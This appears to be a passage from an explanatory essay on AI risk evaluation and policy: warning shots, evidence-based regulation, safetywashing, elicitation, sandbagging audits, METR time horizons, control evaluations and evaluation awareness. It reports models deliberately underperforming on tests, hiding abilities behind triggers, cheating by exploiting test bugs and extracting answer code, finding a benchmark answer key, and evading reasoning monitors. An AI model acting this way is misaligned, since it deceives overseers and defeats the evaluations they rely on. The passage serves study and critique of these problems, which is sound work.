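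Whether warnings arrive unprovoked depends largely on whether AIs can reliably hide their scheming before they can take over. Another commenter supposed that scheming AIs can reliably hide above some capability level X, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study schemers only below X, but their methods would have to work up to Y. The schemers they caught might also be unrepresentative, because they would be the ones that had trouble hiding. If takeover becomes possible before reliable hiding does, failed attempts are much more likely. Waiting to attempt a takeover also works best if an AI would accept a later model taking over in its place. An AI that aimed only at its own success would have more reason to risk an early attempt.

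In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said he would agree that people had several chances to learn if he expected AIs to repeatedly scheme against their developer, seize its data centre and get caught before any AI could succeed. He did not expect this, because he thought progress would be continuous but too fast.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares first answer "Maybe". They rule out warning shots only from a superintelligence, which they think would not act so clumsily that people could stop it. A weaker AI might cause a disaster, but people could blame something else. For example, if a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a biological weapon, companies might conclude that they needed a smarter AI that was harder to trick. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which examines scenarios such as AI-caused pandemics and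 attacks on infrastructure, also finds it quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response.

People also have to understand a warning well enough to correct the fault behind it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable origin to a damaged wire near a leaky coolant line, and identified the materials and the oxygen atmosphere that had made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies, by contrast, retrain a model until the unwanted behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

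*Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* uses the *Titan* submersible as an example of a warning that people failed to understand. Its operator, OceanGate, had fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. After several more dives, the hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. The sensors worked, but OceanGate had no theory for deciding which readings meant it must stop diving.

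### Whether model internals could supply the theory

Evidence about a model's internal workings could distinguish two systems that behave alike, because they may produce that behaviour in different ways. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in principle. With a sufficiently developed theory of cognition, researchers could try to read an AI's mind and predict what state it would enter if it saw a real chance to take over. They could also design simulations that, according to the theory, would produce a very similar state.

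Even so, researchers would have developed the theory by studying AIs from Before. A superintelligence's internals might differ greatly from those of the models they studied, particularly if earlier AIs had designed it. Looking inside a model therefore answers the objection that behaviour alone cannot reveal its aims, but researchers would still have to predict how those aims will change. Yudkowsky and Soares think an adequate theory would have to explain what drives an AI's behaviour, how the balance among those drives shifts as it gains new options, and how it would change itself if it could.

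The history of physics gives some reason to think that safe evidence could support such a theory. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity accounted for a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, without anyone having to travel near the speed of light. But the discrepancy was informative only because Newton's theory predicted the orbit so precisely that a tiny error counted against it. AI researchers have many anomalies but no theory that precise. When a model tries to kill its operator in a laboratory scenario, for instance, they can't reliably tell whether it is acting out a familiar story or pursuing an aim.

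One of the book's defenders suggested that a much smaller achievement, a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, would be a sign of progress. GPT-2 Small is a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. Understanding it fully would substantially change the defender's expectations, though probably not their overall view.

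## Partial measures as a foundation or as false confidence

Nobody has the theory of AI minds that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for, so governments must decide without it. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can collect evidence about its effects. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

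Some people conclude that measurement should come before restriction. Others want rules now, chosen mainly for the evidence they would produce. Still others are more suspicious and think tests and reports give developers a justification for continuing.

### Measurement before restriction

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at future risks from advanced AI, and called for risk management "rooted in science and fact". Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both as examples of the view that AI policy should be based on scientific evidence, which they think can go too far.

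The best argument for the view is that premature rules can miss their target. For example, some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which these thresholds do not count. Estimates of future danger may also be a poor guide. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, argue that assigning a probability to catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate it.

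The investor Martin Casado wants lawmakers to wait until they understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what existing computer systems already pose. Researchers can measure some of this. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose comparing people who attempt a task with ordinary tools, such as web search, with people who also have an AI model:

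uplift = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

An uplift of 1 means the model adds nothing, and an uplift of 5 means people do five times as well with it. But Vaccaro and colleagues also find that existing uplift studies have too few participants and lack control groups. Researchers can't ethically stage real attacks, so they have to use safer substitute tasks. A large study can take months, by which time developers may have released a better model. Anyone who waits for marginal risk to be measured could therefore wait indefinitely.

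Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors make a more moderate version of the argument. They reserve the high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy" and support a registry, red-teaming and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The objection is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

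### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, which restricts what developers may do with their systems. But they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which governs how developers work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation.

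The 15 goals listed for process regulation include registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. A government can adopt these goals without first deciding which AI risks are most serious.

They mainly argue that the evidence will not accumulate by itself. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly warn companies against putting known hazards in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later obtain the documents. A duty to keep records would weaken the incentive to leave hazards undocumented, especially if courts could compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. If lawmakers demand evidence of harm before they require disclosure, they are waiting for evidence that companies have reasons not to produce.

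A lack of observed harm can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and his co-authors think this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

Critics worry that such duties would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation. On the burden, the paper argues that major developers have already promised to do the most demanding items, such as risk assessments, though this is a better answer for large companies than for small ones. As for heavier regulation, any later restrictions would come from lawmakers whom the new information had persuaded.

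The hope that modest rules will lead to adequate ones is still mostly untested. By early 2026, China, the European Union and the United States had begun to introduce measures such as disclosure and incident reporting to produce more evidence. But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well AI risk management works in practice.

### Tests as a licence to continue

The most critical view is that tests that cannot stop a release mainly help to justify it. A company that had tested nothing would have to defend selling a product it did not understand, but one that has run tests can point to a long report, and lawmakers may feel less need to act. Leicht comes close to this view in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. He considers evaluations a cornerstone of AI safety policy but warns that "more uptake of evals in the current situation might make things worse."

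Whether a test can be worse than no test depends on what the developer would have done without it. In the invented example from the start, a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Passing the test lowers that chance to 2.4% if 10% of unsafe models pass, but only to 16.7% if 80% do.

Suppose a developer will accept a risk of up to 10%. Without a test, it puts the risk at 20% and holds the model back. It then runs the weak test and mistakes it for the strong one. The model passes, and the developer releases it, believing the risk is 2.4%. Passing the weak test lowers the estimate only to 16.7%, which is still above the developer's limit.

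A limit of 10% implies that the developer considers one unsafe release as bad as nine safe releases are good. If it treats 1,000 such models this way, it releases 800 safe ones and 160 unsafe ones, for a net result of

800 − (9 × 160) = −640

Holding back all 1,000 would have given a result of zero, so it would have been better not to test. In general, testing is worse than not testing when a pass changes the developer's decision from holding back to releasing, and the true risk after the pass is still higher than the developer would knowingly accept. With these numbers, that happens if the highest risk the developer would accept is between 2.4% and 16.7%.

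If the developer's limit were 25%, it would have released every model without testing. Even the weak test would then help by stopping 40 of the 200 unsafe models. Competition makes this case realistic, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

The licence argument is therefore more persuasive about governments than about companies. If lawmakers would have restricted a model but decide not to because of a weak pass, the test may have done harm. The same is true if a developer drops other protections because of a pass.

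A passing score can also be accurate but reflect safeguards outside the model. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a test of responses to harmful requests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores because moderation filters blocked every attack before it reached either model. The scores are relevant to customers who use the models through those filters, but they are not evidence of how the models would behave without them, for instance if someone stole a copy.

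### Effort drawn to what is measurable

Some harms are much easier to test for than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make hostile statements about a group of people, and can check that it has stopped. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which such models still associated different groups with different concepts in subtler ways. Developers who test only for hostile statements can therefore think they have reduced a model's bias more than they have.

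Red-teaming has a similar gap. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, these exercises usually end once the model produces harmful content, so nobody learns whether a person could have used that content to do harm.

Publicity also affects what evaluators study. Leicht points out that a frightening ability makes almost as good a headline when a model shows it 1% of the time as when the rate is 50%. Evaluators therefore have little incentive to measure how often it appears. Developers may benefit from the headline too, because a dangerous ability suggests a powerful product.

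The easy measurements are still useful because they can warn of the dangers they cover. They mislead when people treat an unmeasured danger as small.

### Alarms that become routine

When Leicht wrote his essay, no jurisdiction required a new model to achieve particular evaluation results before release. Developers published worrying results and released the models anyway. If the results showed serious present danger, he argues, evaluators should have called for the releases to stop. If they showed only a worrying trend, as he believes, people presented them too dramatically. Either way, people will take the next alarm less seriously, because sceptics can point to an earlier model that caused alarm and then did no obvious harm.

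A series of releases without a disaster is only weak evidence that warnings about them were wrong. Even if each of ten releases did have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, as warned, and the risks were independent, there would be a 60% chance that no disaster occurred. But a regulator who has seen ten warnings and no disasters may stop taking new warnings seriously.

Leicht suggests that each set of results should lead to a clear recommendation, from no release to unrestricted release. It should also be clear whether a result concerns the present model or future ones. Developers have sometimes acted on worrying results, however. In 2025, several added safeguards when tests could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

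### General progress presented as safety progress

A model's score on a safety test may rise simply because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. Using principal component analysis, they found the single combination of scores that varied most across the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by safety, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of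 the other.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get past refusals | −0.31 |
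| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. The negative correlations are a warning, because they mean that more capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

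The choice of formula can be enough to create the problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = calibration error + p(1 − p)

Here p is how often the model is right, assuming it is always equally confident. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and claims 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and claims 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. The first model's score is better only because it is more accurate. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

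An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If a model repeats fewer misconceptions, its users are better informed, whatever the cause. But the score cannot show that safety work was responsible, and it may not predict what a more capable model would choose to do. A system that was hiding harmful aims could do very well on ETHICS, because the test measures whether a system recognises moral norms, not whether it follows them.

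Later studies support a narrower version of the claim. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that models' tendency to make unsafe choices was only weakly related to their general capability. It measured capability with LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. Ren's team had treated the same ranking, under its earlier name, as a measure of alignment. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found that violations fell in five of nine product families when a new model replaced an old one, and rose in the other four. Neither result suggests that models automatically behave more safely as they become more capable.

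Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the correlation between a safety test and a general knowledge test can depend on how researchers score the same answers. They tested models on R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents at work are safe or unsafe. The correlation was 0.71 when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only the safe ones. On R-Judge's official score, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models.

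Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish refusing a task from being unable to do it, so a weak model can look safe. The researchers ran each model only once per benchmark, but the differences are large enough that a single "safety score" is a poor basis for choosing between models.

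### Declaring the assumptions

The developer in the release example made its mistake because it never had to justify trusting the test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. Under this rule, the developer would have had to give evidence that only 10% of unsafe models pass.

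They identify three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous ability:

1. The evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task.
3. The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

Claims about future models depend on more conditions than claims about current ones. Precursor capabilities must appear before the dangerous ones, and the gap between them must be wide enough for someone to notice. Evaluators must also track everything that makes models more capable and forecast its effects accurately.

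Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the three assumptions about existing models when the danger is misuse by people. Giving evaluators more access than the public has, such as a version of the model without safety training, would help. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, which might find routes to harm that no human has thought of. For future models, they say nobody can currently show that precursors will appear before dangerous capabilities or that the gap between them will be wide enough.

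Under the proposed rule, development should stop if the evaluations reveal too much danger or if the developer cannot justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions must hold with very high probability.

The obvious objection is that few developers could ever comply. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that some of the assumptions are impossible to justify at present. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore halt most work on advanced AI. People who want risks measured before AI is restricted would say that this reverses the burden of proof, because developers would have to stop even though no one had demonstrated a danger. A defender of the rule can answer that the alternative is to let developers claim their systems are safe on grounds they cannot defend.

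A government could also adopt the declaration without the automatic stop. Every developer can list its assumptions and admit which ones it cannot support, and requiring this would be the kind of process regulation Casper and his co-authors want. It would make a weak test harder to mistake for a strong one, though it would not prevent a dangerous release. Developers might learn to publish the same caveats with every model and release it anyway.

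## Whether a test can show what a model cannot do

If developers had to declare their assumptions, they would have to defend the claim that their evaluators drew out everything the model could do. Researchers can check this assumption more directly than most of the others by giving more help to a model that failed a test and seeing whether it still fails.

A model's score depends on how people run it, including the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and any extra training. If s(e) is the score under one such arrangement, e, then

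ability = the highest s(e) over every possible e

Evaluators can try only some arrangements, so their best genuine result is a lower bound on the model's ability. To set an upper bound, they would need good reason to think that no untried arrangement would do much better. Barnett and Thiergart find no principled way to tell whether better elicitation is possible.

### Why a failure proves little

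The simplest reason a test can miss what a model can do is weak elicitation, meaning the testers did not draw out its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of the memory a program has set aside. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the tools and procedures that surround a model. The model then exploited 71% on a first attempt and 100% over several, so the 5% score had understated what it could do by a factor of 20.

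Extra attempts matter because an attacker often needs only one success. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently AI systems learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles, offers a recent parallel. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with a specialised layer that rival developers could not use. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. The puzzles are not dangerous, so the gap is evidence about elicitation, not risk. But it suggests that an outside evaluator with generic tools can get much weaker results from a model than its developer can. A developer also has more reason to look for the setup that produces the highest score when it is advertising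 a model than when a high score would oblige it to add protections.

Test tasks can also be poor substitutes for real ones. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably answer about 60% of similar questions, but this does not show how well it could break into a company's network. The network might be harder than the questions, or it might have a weakness that the evaluators didn't think to include.

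Better tools may also be developed after the test, and the maximum in the definition covers methods that nobody has invented yet. A model can also learn from material in its prompt without further training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skill this way. A company can retest a model that runs on its own servers and withdraw it if necessary, but it cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) anyone can download. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues therefore call for "malicious fine-tuning" tests before such a release, in which evaluators retrain the model to cause harm to see how dangerous it can become.

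### Sandbagging

Evaluators can reduce all of these errors with more effort. Sandbagging is different because the model would be deliberately underperforming on the test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* to test whether evaluators could detect it.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, unless their input contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of similar size then had to work out which models were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had prepared them.

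The red team made both sandbaggers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and trained them to imitate the 8-billion-parameter version, so their wrong answers looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. One sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools was indented with the usual four spaces. It used its full ability when the indentation was two spaces.

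In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's estimate of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
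|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than tossing a coin. In each phase it caught one of the two sandbaggers, but it wrongly accused all three honest models in the first phase and two of them in the second. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues decline to infer general detection rates from such small numbers. In an easier practice round with five simpler models, reading transcripts and varying prompts mostly worked, but the blue team still missed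 one sandbagger.

The blue team had more success at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, where later analysis indicated that it would probably have exposed Oak. The same training raised some honest models' scores, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. But for evaluators who only want to know what a model can do, a higher score is a better lower bound on its ability, whether the model had been hiding that ability or had needed an example.

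This remedy may work less well on a model that sandbags for its own aims. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than such a model. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that specially prepared models could keep underperforming during training that rewarded success. However, monitors detected these models, and training on correct examples restored the ability.

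Training on examples also requires someone to know the right answer. Evaluators can supply it for a known software flaw, but Barnett and Thiergart object that evaluators cannot supply it for a kind of flaw no human has discovered, so the method is least useful for abilities beyond those of people.

METR looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, using another AI system to review it. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR judged sandbagging unlikely but expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The check depends on how closely a model's written reasoning matches what it does. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its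 reasoning in some tests, according to the system card quoted in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### When models outgrow the test

A model can also become too capable for a test to measure. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that people can't answer by searching the web, came out in 2023, and models matched human performance on it within a year. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, so two models that both reach 100% may differ greatly.

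METR's time horizon was meant to last longer because it measures tasks in human working time, which has no maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

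Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

The curve is informative only if the suite has enough tasks near the horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 1 and the ten longest tasks each take a person 16 hours. A model with a horizon of 100 hours would complete 8.6 of the ten on average, and one with a horizon of 300 hours would complete 9.5. A difference of about one task would change the estimate threefold. In 2026, METR could estimate the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours", because few of METR's tasks were that long.

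METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR added that its prompts could also have affected how often the model cheated.

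Three ways of scoring the cheating gave three very different horizons:

- METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts this roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.
- Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.
- Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, but with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reports. The upper end is over five years of full-time work.

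METR considered none of these figures robust. If a model cheats on a task, evaluators don't learn whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability. The lowest figure would be especially poor assurance, because the model lowered it by showing skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system.

METR published a new version of the measurement on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that would take a person about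 one working week. METR can therefore measure longer time horizons than before, but any error in its estimates of human time carries over into those measurements.

Kinniment and colleagues also tried open-ended tasks that call for judgement. They had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier and models manage much shorter tasks. This is a reasonable objection to reading a week-long horizon as the ability to replace a researcher for a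 week. But the poor results don't set an upper bound on what models can do, because they too depend on how well people have learned to use the models.

Evaluators can also examine what a model does inside the company that built it. METR did this at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Internal records may reveal abilities that a fixed set of tasks cannot, but when the evidence is withheld, outsiders have to trust the people who have seen it.

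### A bound for misuse

For misuse, evaluators only need to know what attackers could get a model to do, which is less than everything it could do. If evaluators can get at least as much out of the model as any attacker could, and still can't make it useful for an attack, their failure sets a practical upper bound on what attackers could do with it.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that a test can in principle show what a model cannot do, provided evaluators have more access to the model than attackers do. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Evaluators may also be able to elicit more from a model than amateurs can, but not more than a government with specialist staff. Because governments keep their abilities secret, it is hard to know how much elicitation would be enough.

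One reply is that evaluators can concentrate on less capable attackers, because a well-equipped government has little need of a model weaker than its own experts. Barnett and Thiergart think this is reasonable while models do not greatly exceed human abilities. The argument fails once a model can do something the experts cannot, or can do ordinary work so cheaply that attacks become possible on a new scale. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart also thought existing evaluations were very likely to miss important threats or draw out too little of what models can do.

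The argument does not apply to a model acting on its own. Evaluators would have to use the model's abilities better than the model itself can. Securing the weights would not preserve the evaluators' advantage, because the model already has access to itself. The model might also have a reason to hide an ability from evaluators, whereas a criminal trying to misuse the model would want it to perform as well as possible.

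### From inability to safeguards

Even without a strict upper bound on a model's abilities, a large margin can make a claim of inability persuasive. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low risk for automating AI research and for copying itself beyond human control, partly because its 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. Even if better elicitation had tripled the top of that range, the horizon would have been only 17.5 hours. This reasoning was sound because such threats seemed to require much longer work and the model was a small step from others that METR had studied.

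Such margins are now disappearing. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris's prediction that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". By November 2026, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the system card that Zvi quotes. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying on what it called its strongest safeguards yet rather than on an argument that the model lacked these dangerous capabilities.

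Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the new claim is "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard". To support it, evaluators test the safeguards. Some tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, or whether it lies when it has a reason to. Control evaluations assume that the model is trying to defeat its safety measures. People, often with help from AI, play a hostile model and propose ways around the measures, such as behaving well during testing and dangerously afterwards. The evaluators then check whether the model could carry out those plans. Shlegeris compares this to a bank, which expects a few dishonest tellers and tries to make sure they can't easily steal.

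Assuming that a model has harmful goals makes evaluation easier, because evaluators don't have to find out what its goals actually are. Developers can also limit the model's tools and number of attempts, which leaves evaluators with fewer setups to consider than if they had to support a claim about everything the model could do.

But "the safeguards hold" means that nobody can get past them, which is also a claim about inability and can be wrong for the same reasons. The testers may not try hard enough, their attacks may differ from real ones, and better attacks may appear later. A model might also deliberately underperform when evaluators ask it to carry out a plan for escaping control. Control evaluations therefore provide the strongest assurance when the testers, with their AI assistants, are better than the model at finding ways around the safeguards. That advantage becomes harder to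 keep as models improve.

Bengio and colleagues report that some models outperform PhD-level experts on certain tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards developers rely on to protect these models.

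## Whether models behave in tests as they do in use

Tests of safeguards and tests of a model's tendencies both rely on the assumption that the model would act the same way with real users. It may act differently if it can tell a test from real work. Researchers call recognizing a test "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it. For example, on BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the unusually specific questions that it was taking a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it.

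The term does not imply that a model is conscious. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, treat the signs of a test simply as an input that can change what a model does. They measure the change as

evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate in use

In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that it schemes in no more than 10% of real tasks. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false. Repeating the test would not reveal the error, because every repetition would measure the same 5%.

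### How researchers measure awareness

The most common way to measure how often a model recognises a test is to have another AI model search its reasoning for remarks such as "this could be a test". Developers publish the rate of these remarks in their system cards. The rate is only a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evaluators can also ask the model afterwards whether the task was a test. But the question itself is a hint, and models guessed "test" too often in experiments that The Decoder reported in 2025. The answer also doesn't show whether the model had noticed signs of a test while it was working.

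How often a model recognises tests when asked and how often it mentions being tested unprompted can move in opposite directions. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, but raised the possibility of being tested unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a reason not to conclude that a model is less aware of tests because it mentions them less often.

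A third method is to look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in words and found such signs in about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Other researchers use probes, which are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

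*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes probes for detecting evaluation awareness in six openly available models. Each probe scored above 0.7 at its best layer. But on a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. A probe's output on a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

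None of these three measures shows that awareness affects the result. A request for help with a bomb may look like a test, but the model may also refuse such a request from anyone. Suspicion and refusal would then occur together even if the suspicion had no effect. To find out whether it has one, researchers have to change the model's recognition of the test while keeping the task the same, and see whether the behaviour changes. They can do this by editing the model's written reasoning or by adjusting its internal activity (steering).

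### What happens when researchers change it

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, published a study in which they edited models' reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, describes the method in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers removed passages that mentioned a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. Neither edit changed the behaviour completely. Hobbhahn suggests that the model may have several competing aims, or that it may still recognise the test after the passages are removed.

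The study mainly aimed to train models not to scheme, and covert behaviour fell. But some of this training at least doubled how often the models mentioned tests, so part of the drop may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

Anthropic researchers searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for features, patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning, that had become much stronger during alignment training. Many of these responded to fake or suspicious content. When the researchers steered the model by suppressing some of them, it mentioned tests much less often and showed more misaligned behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the rise in misaligned behaviour more cautiously, as occurring "in some cases" in scenarios designed to tempt the model.

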